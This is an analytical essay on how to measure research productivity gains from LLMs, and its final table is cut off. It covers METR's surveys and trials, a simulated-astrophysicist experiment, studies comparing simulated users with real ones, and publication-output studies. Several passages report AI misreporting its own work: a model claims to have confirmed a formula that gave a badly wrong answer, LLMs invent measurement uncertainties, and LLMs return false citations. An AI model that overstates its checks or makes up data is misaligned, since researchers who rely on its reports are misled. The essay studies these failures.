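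A single quick extra task can raise the speed gain far above the value gain. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. In a 40-hour week, the website takes four hours instead of 120. If AI doesn't affect the other 36 hours, the week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, a speed gain of 3.9x.

If the website is worth as much to the academic as six hours of ordinary research, the week's output is worth 42 hours of research instead of 40, a value gain of 1.05x. If the website is worth nothing, the academic has lost 10% of the week. In either case, the academic would honestly report a speedup of 3.9x.

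METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI makes it quick. Such tasks may be common. METR found that in eight code changes by one of its staff, 47% of the estimated time needed without AI was for work the person would not have done without it. If that share applied to someone reporting a 3x speed gain, and the extra work had no value, their value gain would be about 1.6x. That is within the survey's range, but one person's code changes can't explain the answers of 349 people.

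Respondents may also interpret a question about speed in two ways, thinking of either the tasks they did before AI or the tasks they do now. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's staff surveys think of their current tasks. In one of these surveys, in March 2026, the median answer was a 4x gain in output. Kwa (2026) estimated the gain from coding agents at about 2.5x, although others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Some of the difference could come from AI's help with work other than coding.

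### How far to trust the answers

METR checked whether respondents' answers were consistent, and removed ten people whose answers had many problems. The different measures of value were moderately correlated, but answers to two questions that should have agreed often didn't. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced half as much value without it.

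Consistent answers can still be wrong, so METR looked more closely at seven respondents who had claimed a value gain of at least 10x on two or more questions. It inspected public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. It doubted the claims of two others because their descriptions didn't fit what it knew of the tools. One respondent seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was more a gain in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

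These were the most extreme answers, so the results are weak evidence about someone who reported 1.5x. The survey also has a more general sampling problem, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. Other respondents came from X and METR's own contacts.

METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. They may have lowered their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial, which would make their answers more accurate if other people's were too high. Or they may have given that trial too much weight and guessed too low. AI may also help less with their work, or they may be less able to switch to tasks where it helps more. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, but the survey can't show which is right. Finding out would require timing METR's staff and another group on similar work.

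Survey answers can also change a great deal from year to year. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools improved over that year, so the fall more likely reflects different respondents or changed expectations than a real loss of that size. This is a reason to be cautious about any single survey figure, including the nearly seven hours a week that scientists in Google's survey said they saved.

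### Better questions and better records

Self-reports are more reliable for comparing tasks than for measuring the size of a gain, since even METR's developers could tell which tasks suited AI better. Surveys can also show whether AI makes the work less tiring or whether someone would have done it at all without AI, which a log of working hours can't.

METR recommends asking about value rather than speed, and asking managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased than the workers. But managers may see the finished report and not the time someone spent correcting it. METR also wants shorter surveys, because many respondents complained of fatigue. It plans to survey the same people again, which would show whether their forecasts came true.

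METR also suggests giving survey respondents a reason to answer carefully when asked what share of their salary they would give up to keep AI for a month. The median answer was 29%, which METR thinks is weak evidence, partly because employers receive much of the benefit. Researchers could tell respondents that there is some chance they will actually lose their AI access.

Time records remove only some of the guesswork, because the time a task would have taken without AI still has to be estimated. METR analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff who used Claude Code in January 2026. It measured their working time from when they typed messages, and had an LLM estimate how long an experienced engineer would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x. When several of the staff estimated their own savings day by day, every estimate was lower than the figure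 from the transcripts. Estimates based on time records are therefore not always more conservative than people's own.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a similar method on the public code of OpenAI's Codex. For 41 core contributors, it estimated how many hours each day's merged changes would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimate exceeded 24 hours on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Without AI, the contributors would have built less or built it differently, and Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved. The estimates came from three LLMs and varied widely. For a typical change, the highest was 2.5 times the lowest.

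Experts can directly measure how long tasks take them without LLM help by running a small version of METR's trial on their own work. If their tasks varied as much as METR's, 20 tasks would be enough to detect a 3x speed gain, with an interval of roughly 1.7x to 5x, but far too few to detect a 20% time saving.

### Trials can understate gains too

Both trials and surveys can misjudge the average gain from AI. METR found in late 2025 that a trial can lose the people and tasks with the most to gain, which would lead it to understate the average. A survey with a 2% response rate may overstate it if enthusiasts are more likely to answer. The true average could then lie between the two estimates, though not necessarily near the middle.

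The late-2025 trial's estimates correspond to speed gains of about 1.04x for new developers and 1.2x for returning ones, far below the survey's 3x. Misjudgement doesn't explain all of this difference, because the survey came later, covered other kinds of work, and let respondents count tasks they would never have done by hand.

The same problem affects comparisons across the wider literature. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, found that studies of perceived productivity gave more positive results than studies that measured it objectively. But METR points out that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys are more recent, so improvements in the tools could explain part of the gap.

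The error from 2025 can't be used to correct the 2026 survey, because the result depends on how the error is applied. A reported 3x speed gain means 67% less time. If respondents were wrong by 39 percentage points, as METR's developers were, the true gain would be about 1.4x. If they were wrong by the same ratio (a task took 119 minutes when they thought it took 80), it would be about 2x. The error may also shrink when the gain is large, because it's much harder to confuse two hours with twenty than 80 minutes with 119.

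Even after Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about the size of the effect (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't easily judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

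## Can simulated researchers stand in for real ones?

Trials with working researchers are expensive, and METR's second trial lost some of the people and tasks it most needed. One alternative is to experiment on simulated users, which are LLMs prompted to act as people. A simulated researcher never refuses to work without AI. It also doesn't remember earlier attempts at a task, as a person would, so an experimenter can give it the same task without assistance and again with several styles of assistance.

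Simulation is also cheap. *AI Cosplaying as Astrophysicists* (Huang, 2026) collected 12,960 pieces of simulated research work. If a person had spent half an hour on each, at the $150 an hour METR paid its developers, wages would have totalled about $970,000.

### 144 simulated astrophysicists

Huang, a physicist at Washington University in St. Louis, began the project as an April Fools' Day idea but ran it as a serious experiment and published the prompts, tasks and results. Each of the 144 simulated researchers had one of four career stages, from new graduate student to senior researcher. Their AI awareness (knowing what AI tools can do and when to distrust them) and their willingness to verify were each low, medium or high. Each of the 36 combinations had four simulated researchers.

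Each simulated researcher got 18 short tasks, three from each of six families: writing and editing, extraction, debugging, derivation, creative problem solving and critique. No two researchers got the same task, so there were 2,592 tasks in total. One task asked for a black hole's Eddington ratio, which is its brightness divided by the brightness at which its light would push infalling gas away. Another asked for a critique of the claim that a small shift in a cosmological result was evidence of new physics.

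The LLM did every task five times, once unassisted and once in each of four assisted styles. The main run used Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Huang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 8B. Qwen graded the work in both runs, using a rubric and a reference answer.

### A speed bonus without a clock

Huang combined the grades into a single number called utility:

**U = 0.55 × score + 0.25 × completion − 0.35 × catastrophic failure + 0.10 × (0.5 − difficulty) + 0.05 × speed bonus**

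The score runs from 0 to 1. Completion and catastrophic failure are each 0 or 1. A catastrophic failure is an answer that is fabricated, dangerously wrong or deeply broken. A task's difficulty is the same whether or not the model has assistance, so subtracting unassisted from assisted utility cancels it out.

The speed bonus differs by style of use, so it does not cancel out when styles are compared. Huang set it at 0 for unassisted work, 0.03 for heavy verification, 0.08 for cautious use, 0.10 for low verification and 0.12 for overtrusting use. Huang assumed these values and did not measure how long a researcher would take with any style. Cautious use therefore starts 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004 ahead of unassisted work before the model has written anything.

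The bonus is large enough to change the sign of the main result. With Qwen, cautious use raised the average score by 0.0032, lowered completion by 0.0008 and raised catastrophic failures by 0.0112 (about one more in every 90 tasks). Huang reports a utility gain of 0.0017, which becomes a loss of 0.0023 without the bonus.

The reported gain does not differ clearly from zero (95% interval −0.0042 to +0.0077), and neither does the figure without the bonus (−0.0082 to +0.0037). The gain in the DeepSeek run is more robust. It falls from 0.0184 to 0.0144 without the bonus, but the interval stays above zero (0.0073 to 0.0215).

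A speed bonus would be reasonable if assistance saved time, but its size should be based on measurements. METR's developers in early 2025 were slower with assistance, so simulating them would have required a penalty instead.

The bonus also affects the comparison between styles. With Qwen, heavy verification scored 0.0049 lower than cautious use, and Huang suggests that this may reflect the time that intensive checking takes. But the experiment penalises that time only through the formula, and that penalty accounts for 0.0025 of the difference.

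### Two models, two different answers

The table compares cautious use with unassisted work in the Qwen run, with and without the speed bonus.

| Task family | Change in utility | Without the speed bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Creative problem solving | +0.047 | +0.043 |
| Critique | +0.016 | +0.012 |
| Extraction | +0.014 | +0.010 |
| Debugging | +0.013 | +0.009 |
| Writing and editing | +0.004 | 0.000 |
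| Derivation | −0.083 | −0.087 |

Derivations account for nearly all of the overall increase in catastrophic failures. They made up a sixth of the tasks, and their catastrophic failure rate rose by 6.5 percentage points. On the other five task families combined, utility rose by about 0.015 even without the bonus.

Some of the wrong answers were far off. In the overtrusting style, for example, Qwen gave an Eddington ratio of 560 when the right answer was about 0.5. It also wrote that it had confirmed the formula and the units.

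The DeepSeek run gave a different picture. Derivation improved under all four assisted styles, and heavy verification became the best style overall.

| Style | Instructions to the model | Utility change with Qwen | Utility change with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Use AI for a draft, but check key claims independently | +0.0017 | +0.0184 |
| Heavy verification | Rederive equations and check arithmetic, units and code line by line | −0.0032 | +0.0280 |
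| Low verification | Make at most a light check and work quickly | Below both | Positive |
| Overtrusting | Rely on the draft unless an error is obvious | Below both | About zero |

The intervals for cautious use in the two runs don't overlap, although the tasks, instructions and grader were the same. Each interval reflects chance differences between tasks but not the choice of model, which mattered more. Huang concludes that the effect of assistance depends on the task, the style of use and the model, and does not claim to have measured the productivity of human astronomers.

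Huang also suggests that a stronger model can bring gains even when its output is only lightly checked. The published comparisons can't establish this, because they report how much each model's performance changed between conditions but not its starting level. DeepSeek may have gained more on derivations because its unassisted work was worse. Neither 8-billion-parameter model is a guide to the leading models of late 2026, the best of which rarely get well-defined derivations wrong.

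### Assistance without an assistant

Huang's experiment compared five ways of prompting the same LLM. For the assisted styles, Huang told the model to behave as though it had AI help, and the model wrote its answer in a single response. No second model supplied a draft, so the simulated researchers received no actual assistance. The same LLM also produced the unassisted work.

A real researcher who consults an LLM gets text, and often knowledge, that they didn't have before. Qwen had the same knowledge in all five conditions. It also had no draft to accept or reject, so Huang's experiment didn't measure how often drafts are right or how often an expert catches the wrong ones.

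Huang deliberately left out the second model. Including one would have meant choosing which model to use, how to prompt it and how to present its drafts, and any of these choices could have affected the comparison between styles. This is a good reason if the aim is to compare instructions, but leaving out the second model also removes the part of the process that determines whether assistance helps a person.

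Huang also strengthened the wording of the instructions, because in an earlier test the styles had not changed the model's behaviour enough. Someone else might have strengthened it differently and got a different ranking.

With Qwen, heavy verification raised catastrophic failures by 2.5 percentage points, more than twice the increase under cautious use. This is surprising because a physicist who rederives an equation and checks the units should make fewer severe errors. Huang had turned off reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, so Qwen had to write its answer and any checks in one pass. Perhaps the extra instructions interfered with solving the problem more than they helped.

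The grading may also be unreliable. Comparing the same task across styles cancels any leniency that applies equally to all of them. But Qwen also received the model's notes on its checks, and may have given higher grades to answers with more thorough notes. A note could describe checks that had missed an enormous error, as in the Eddington example. Qwen also marked some correct code repairs as wrong. Huang overrode those grades for a narrow set of debugging tasks, but grades for other kinds of task may contain similar mistakes.

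### Can a prompt create a postdoc?

Huang's simulated senior researcher and new graduate student were the same model given different descriptions. Tests suggest that such role prompts are a poor way to change what a model can do. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 4* that telling a model it was an expert did not reliably improve its accuracy on difficult academic questions. Telling it that it was a layperson or a small child often lowered its accuracy.

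Even so, a prompt may not lower a model's accuracy to the level of the person it describes. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared LLMs with 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren on reading tests. The children answered about 69% of questions correctly. Six models, told to answer as a typical ten- or eleven-year-old who might make mistakes, got between 95.6% and 98.5% right. The spread of the children's scores was closer to that of random guessing than to that of any model.

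A model can't forget what it knows in order to play a novice, which *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the competence paradox. Balog and Bakken got closer to the children's results by limiting how much of each text the model could use when answering. The equivalent for a simulated graduate student would be to restrict the model's access to knowledge and methods. Huang instead stated in the prompt that the model's expertise was 0.28 out of 1.

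Prompts about checking habits have similar problems. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) used an earlier experiment in which 50 people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. People relied on the AI's answer 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the subject, when it began confidently, and 6% to 15% of the time when it began with doubt.

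Wang and Hu gave several open-weight models the same choice. One model never relied on the answer, while another usually did, even when the answer began by expressing doubt. The closest model was off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its average error on the differences between subjects was 8.3 points, larger than the 4.6-point error from assuming no differences.

Wang and Hu then gave some of the models varied descriptions of the person to simulate, including how often that person checked answers. This brought one model's overall reliance closer to people's, cutting its average error from 38 points to 20, but its error on the differences between subjects rose from 10 points to 17. Huang's study was meant to measure differences between conditions, and a simulation that gets the average level right may still get those differences wrong. They tested no leading commercial model, and their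 human data come from a single small study.

### Simulated users compared with real ones

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, provides the clearest comparison of real and simulated people using an LLM. In autumn 2024, the researchers gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, often an internet search. The researchers later replaced the participants with LLMs that consulted the same three models.

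The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Real users did so less than 34.5% of the time with any of the models, significantly less often than the control group. The published odds ratio implies that the control group succeeded in slightly under half of cases. Comparing the simulated users with this control group would therefore have suggested that LLMs help people recognise what is wrong, when real users did worse with them.

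Simulated users were also a poor guide to which scenarios real users would find difficult. When simulated users scored ten points higher on a scenario at choosing where to seek care, real users scored only two to three points higher. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated. The simulated users were also far too consistent with one another. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly.

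Transcripts of the real conversations help explain the gap. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out important information. People also overlooked good suggestions. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% of conversations, nearly twice as often as its users named one in their answers. Huang's simulation had no conversation in which either problem could occur.

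These participants were members of the public, and researchers should be better at describing a problem in their own field. But experts can also leave out information a model needs, as some developers in METR's study did.

Two studies of customer service found related problems. In both, an AI agent handled requests such as changing a flight or returning a purchase, and the researchers compared how well it did with real customers and with simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 451 people, 31 simulators and 165 tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 tasks and participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The figures below from *Lost in Simulation* are for the participants in the United States.

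| Agent's success rate | With real users | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, all tasks | 63.6% | Up to 77.8% |
| Seshadri and colleagues, hardest tasks | 30.8% | 0% |
| Seshadri and colleagues, moderately hard tasks | 39.0% | 60% |

Zhou and colleagues say that language models simulating users create an "easy mode" for agents. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% for real people, and it almost never sent a short message. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once and cooperate when the agent made a mistake. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers rewrote one simulator's prompt to correct the differences they had found, some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 71 to 65 out of 100.

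Averages can hide these errors. Seshadri and colleagues chose the 18 tasks in their study so that the agent's success rate with simulated users would average 50%. With real Americans it averaged 45%, but within each level of difficulty the two rates differed by an average of 15 points. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks could be chance, because the researchers chose tasks on which the agent had failed in five simulated runs, and five runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate. That can't explain why simulated users did so much better than real ones on the moderately hard tasks.

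The choice of simulator also affected the agent's success rate. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 76% of the time when Sonnet 4.5 did. Evaluators could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the agent.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) gives more favourable evidence for simulated users in mathematics tutoring and document writing. When simulators were given detailed user profiles, their ratings of AI assistants correlated with human ratings at more than 0.7, at 3% of the cost. That may be good enough to choose the best few of 18 assistants. But a productivity study needs to measure the size of a difference, and a high correlation doesn't show that simulators get the size right.

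None of these studies tested experts doing research, and Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to expert research. Expert users might be easier to simulate because they give clearer instructions, or harder because much of what they know isn't in the prompt.

### Seven astronomy students

*Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (Zabludoff, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small human counterpart to Huang's experiment. In autumn 2025, seven first-year doctoral students at the University of Arizona tried to do original research on galaxies with the help of LLMs. They used versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and most students spent five to ten hours in total using them. By the end of the semester, every student had drafted a paper on an open question, but none of the drafts was ready to submit.

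About half the students thought the LLMs had saved them time. The class had no control group and nobody timed the work, so this is only their impression. Most of the students were also new to research on galaxies, so their experience may not resemble an expert's.

Their accounts agree with Huang's results in some ways. The students found LLMs useful for suggesting research questions, summarising papers and fixing small bugs, and much less useful for complex simulation code. One student was simulating how a clump of dark matter would disturb a group of three stars. The LLMs combined parameters from two papers, which gave the Milky Way a physically impossible gravitational field. ChatGPT and Gemini couldn't find the cause, and the student eventually traced it by hand. But ChatGPT spotted a wrong equation in the same student's code just from a plot of the results.

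Huang's experiment used self-contained tasks, so many of the class's other problems could not have arisen there. In the class, the LLMs returned false citations, wrong links or inaccurate summaries about 20% of the time. They also struggled to download data from astronomical archives. When one student asked for measurement uncertainties that nobody had published, the LLM often made them up by taking 10% of the measured value. An astronomer who didn't check could then give some measurements far too much weight in an analysis.

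The students also changed how they worked as they learned what the LLMs did badly. One spent five or six hours searching the literature with them, grew frustrated with their mistakes and went back to reading without them. That student still used them to look for data and models. Huang's simulated researchers kept to their assigned style and learned nothing from one task to the next. The simulation therefore can't show whether people who begin by trusting an LLM too much soon become more careful, or how much time they lose before they do.

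### What simulation is good for

Simulation is useful for preparing a trial with people. We will learn little from a trial of critique, for example, if the tasks are so easy that everyone finds every error. Running the tasks through several LLMs first can expose ambiguous wording, missing information and answers that the grading rubric doesn't cover. Mistakes at this stage do little harm, because people will still do the real test.

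A simulation can also test the scoring. Huang's run exposed a grader that rejected correct code repairs, a flaw that would have been expensive to discover after paying hundreds of astronomers. Because Huang published the formula and the average results, readers can see that a small assumption about speed changes the sign of the main result. A trial with people could avoid this problem by reporting time, quality and serious errors separately.

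Researchers could also use the failed answers to test how often real experts catch a wrong draft, which the simulation couldn't measure. For example, they could give astrophysicists Qwen's Eddington ratio of 560, along with the note about the checks, and record how many notice the error and how long it takes them.

Using simulation to find promising effects is riskier. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Cui and colleagues of LLMs with the human participants in 156 published experiments. The LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, and they tended to exaggerate effect sizes. Running more simulations doesn't help, because it makes a biased estimate more precise but not less biased.

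### What calibration would need

To draw conclusions about people, researchers would need real and simulated results on the same tasks. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways to combine them. One corrects the average from a small human study like this:

**corrected estimate = human average − λ × (simulated average on the same tasks − simulated average on many more tasks)**

Suppose that astronomers save an average of 20 minutes on 60 tasks, while the simulation predicts 35 minutes for those tasks and 30 minutes for 2,000 others. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 20 − (35 − 30) = 15 minutes. The simulation overestimates the saving on the 60 tasks, but its higher prediction for them suggests that an LLM helps more with those tasks than with the others. If the simulation predicts people's results poorly, λ should be close to zero, which leaves the human average almost unchanged.

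Adding simulated data to human data has helped only a little so far. In one study of moral decisions, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones made the estimate as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have, equivalent to about 13% more human data. A similar gain would have made METR's estimate from 16 developers about as precise as one from 18. Hullman and colleagues point out that by the time researchers have enough human data to correct a simulation, they may no longer need the simulation.

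Calibrating Huang's experiment would mean randomly assigning real astrophysicists to do a sample of the tasks with or without an LLM, timing them, and having experts grade the work without knowing which group it came from. Huang recommends a smaller human study of this kind. The simulation should also include an assistant that writes actual drafts, or the two experiments would measure different things.

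The width of Huang's interval gives a rough idea of how large the human study would have to be. If people's results varied as much as the simulated ones, a study would need about 30 pairs of assisted and unassisted tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a loss as large as Qwen's on derivation. It would need about 740 pairs to detect the gain on critique, and about 65,000 to detect the overall gain of 0.0017. Real researchers probably vary more, which would raise these numbers. A single large department could test the derivation result, but the overall gain is too small to be worth testing.

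## Do gains on single tasks add up to more or better research?

Most trials of LLM assistance measure a single task, but a research project is a series of tasks, and an LLM speeds up only some of them. A biologist who analyses data three times as fast still has to wait for the cells to grow.

### How slow stages limit a project

Suppose AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then speeds up by:

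**overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)**

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. If an LLM makes 40% of the work in a 100-hour project three times as fast, that work takes about 13 hours instead of 40, and the other 60 hours don't change. The project then takes about 73 hours, a speedup of 1.36 times. Even if the LLM-assisted work took no time at all, the project would still take 60 hours.

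| Share of the work sped up | 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

Tripling the speed of 80% of the work saves more time than making 40% of it instant. A tool that is moderately useful at most stages can therefore speed up a project more than one that is extremely useful at a few.

The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks, so it underestimates the overall gain when researchers switch to projects that need more of what AI does well. An economist, for example, might run more simulations and fewer field surveys. But a faster stage can also create work for the slower ones, because more drafts need more reviewing and more hypotheses need more experiments. In that case, the formula overestimates the gain. It also counts only speed, so it misses the improvement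 when a researcher spends the saved hours on extra robustness checks and produces the same number of papers, but better ones.

### More papers after adoption

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a change in output among researchers who posted about 2.1 million preprints between January 2018 and June 2024. The preprints were on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, the largest repositories for physics and computing, biology, and social science respectively.

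Kusumegi and colleagues inferred from abstracts which authors used LLMs, since nobody had recorded it. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. If a later abstract looked enough like the rewritten ones, they counted the paper as LLM-assisted, and they used the date of an author's first such paper as the date of adoption. They then compared how many papers adopters and similar non-adopters posted before and after that date, leaving out papers in core AI fields.

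After adoption, authors' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN, relative to non-adopters.

These estimates are observational, and the method can exaggerate them. Adoption is visible only when someone posts a paper, so an author who posts ten papers has more chances to be flagged than an author who posts one. If a doctoral student starts using ChatGPT while turning a thesis into four papers, the increase in output will look like an effect of ChatGPT. Matching adopters with similar non-adopters accounts for lasting differences between people, but not for a busy period that happens to begin at the same time as adoption. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. But detection also misses authors who edit LLM text heavily, so some supposed non-adopters were using LLMs, which would shrink the measured difference.

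The differences between groups of authors are harder to explain by busy spells. For authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, output rose by 43% on arXiv and 89% on both bioRxiv and SSRN. For authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increase ranged from 24% on arXiv to 46% on SSRN. This gap would make sense if LLMs mainly save time on writing in English, whereas a busy spell should raise output in both groups. Names are a rough guide to an author's first language, though.

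### Does polished writing still indicate good research?

Kusumegi and colleagues also measured how complex each abstract was by the length of its sentences and words. Among papers without signs of LLM use, those with more complex writing were more likely to have been published in a journal or at a conference by June 2024. The opposite was true among LLM-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference.

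Their explanation is that complex LLM prose often disguises weak research. Writing well used to take effort and command of the subject, so editors could treat it as a rough sign of care. Alternatively, reviewers may mark down the most elaborate abstracts because those sound most like ChatGPT. The reversal is a pattern among LLM-assisted papers, so it doesn't show whether they are worse on average than other papers.

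Whatever the explanation, reviewers have lost a shortcut just as they have more papers to read. If every author posts 36% more papers and each paper still needs three reviews, every author must also write 36% more reviews. Measures of the time an author saves with an LLM omit this extra work, because most of it falls on other people.

### More papers on fewer topics

A much larger study in Nature, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. It used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI methods. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But taken together, the AI papers covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than that of the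 other papers.

The threefold difference is weaker evidence of an effect than Kusumegi's 36%, because it compares scientists who use AI with scientists who don't, and those who do may have larger laboratories, more money and more co-authors. The study's data also go back to 1980, so most of the AI in it is machine learning that scientists applied to their data, such as a program that classifies images of cells. The study wouldn't count a biologist who used ChatGPT to polish an abstract.

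The machine learning methods that make scientists more productive could also cause the narrowing. These methods need large datasets, so scientists who want to use them will tend to choose topics that already have them. Each scientist's choice may be sensible, but together these choices could lead science to neglect questions for which nobody has collected the data.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that after researchers adopted LLMs, they cited books 12% more often, and the other works they cited were slightly newer and less well known. This is compatible with the previous finding, though it seems to be the opposite, because it concerns what scientists read rather than what they study. Researchers could use LLMs to find a wider range of references and still all work on the same popular problem.

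### The laboratory study that MIT disowned

For several months, the most prominent evidence of large gains came from *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at MIT. The paper described 1,018 scientists at a materials company that had introduced an AI tool to its research teams in random order. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes.

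The study would have filled a large gap, because it reported using random assignment and following working scientists' output from the laboratory to the product. Economists and journalists cited it widely. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the research, and asked arXiv to remove the paper.

The reported gains were largest for discoveries, smaller for patents and smallest for products. The bottleneck argument predicts this pattern, which may have made the gains more believable. They are no longer evidence for or against that argument, but reviews and forecasts written before May 2025 may still rely on them. The paper's tool proposed new materials and wasn't an LLM, so even genuine results would have had limited relevance to LLM assistance.

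### Where the work piles up

In Google's September 2026 survey on where scientists' projects now get stuck, respondents reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research (Codreanu and colleagues). Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week is a speedup of 1.21 times.

*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a Scientific American article by Hall, reports on a survey of 637 respondents. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The respondents came from online panels and, according to the article, may include too many frequent AI users.

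Even when the backlog of untested hypotheses grows, extra ideas can lead to more discoveries if scientists can pick out the better ones. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 hypotheses a year, and AI raises the number it comes up with from 30 to 60. If one hypothesis in ten is right and the laboratory picks at random, it still makes two discoveries a year. If the longer list or the AI's advice lets it choose hypotheses of which one in five is right, it makes four. The survey doesn't measure how well scientists rank hypotheses, though respondents did report a shift towards safer questions.

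Checking AI output uses up some of the saved time. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking the output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already allow for this, someone who spends a quarter of them on checking has a little over five left, and the speedup falls to 1.15 times.

These are all self-reports, which are unreliable for measuring the size of a gain but probably better for showing where people feel stuck. Even so, the survey can't separate the effect of AI from other causes, because a laboratory that lost its technician or funding would also report a bottleneck in experiments.

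Results are harder to check in some fields than in others. Codreanu contrasts a mathematical proof, which a program can check against formal rules, with a predicted protein function, which someone has to test in a living system. James Zou of Stanford told Hall that laboratories can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. A faster model does not shorten a mouse study that takes six months.

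### What scientists use Claude for

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026, on individual rather than company accounts. Anthropic had an LLM label each session with a field and a task, and compared the results with estimates of how researchers spend their time. The comparison leaves out teaching, reviewing and other work that isn't research, which together take up 63% of researchers' time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) and *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, give the main figures:

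| Task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Relative to the time they spend on each task, scientists used Claude least for ideas and hypotheses and for data gathering. In Anthropic's survey of 528 scientists, these tasks ranked first and second for importance to research results. Data gathering often involves physical work, which may explain the low use there. The low use for ideas is harder to interpret, because a scientist may get an idea from Claude during a session that the classifier labels as data analysis. In OpenAI's study of ChatGPT, however, Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring a new direction often ask ChatGPT what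 to investigate, although they usually supply the idea themselves once they are developing a specific question.

The labels are rough. On 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers, the classifier got the field right 83% of the time and the task 69%. But the broad pattern barely changed when Anthropic kept only the sessions in which the classifier was confident. A more basic limitation is that session counts don't measure time saved, since half an hour of fixing a chart and a whole analysis each count as one session.

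The time estimates also help in judging the publication studies. If writing and communication take up 16% of research time, an LLM that did all of it instantly would speed up research by only 19%. Kusumegi and colleagues found publication increases of 36% to 60%, with models from 2024 or earlier. Some researchers may spend much more than 16% of their time on writing, especially in a second language, and some may have had finished results waiting to be written up. LLMs may also have helped with code. But a good part of the increase probably reflects who adopted LLMs and when, rather than the effect of using them.

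### From twofold to sixteenfold

Anthropic also built an economic model of how much AI could raise scientific output. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports the results:

| Scenario | Fields | Scientific output |
|---|---|---|
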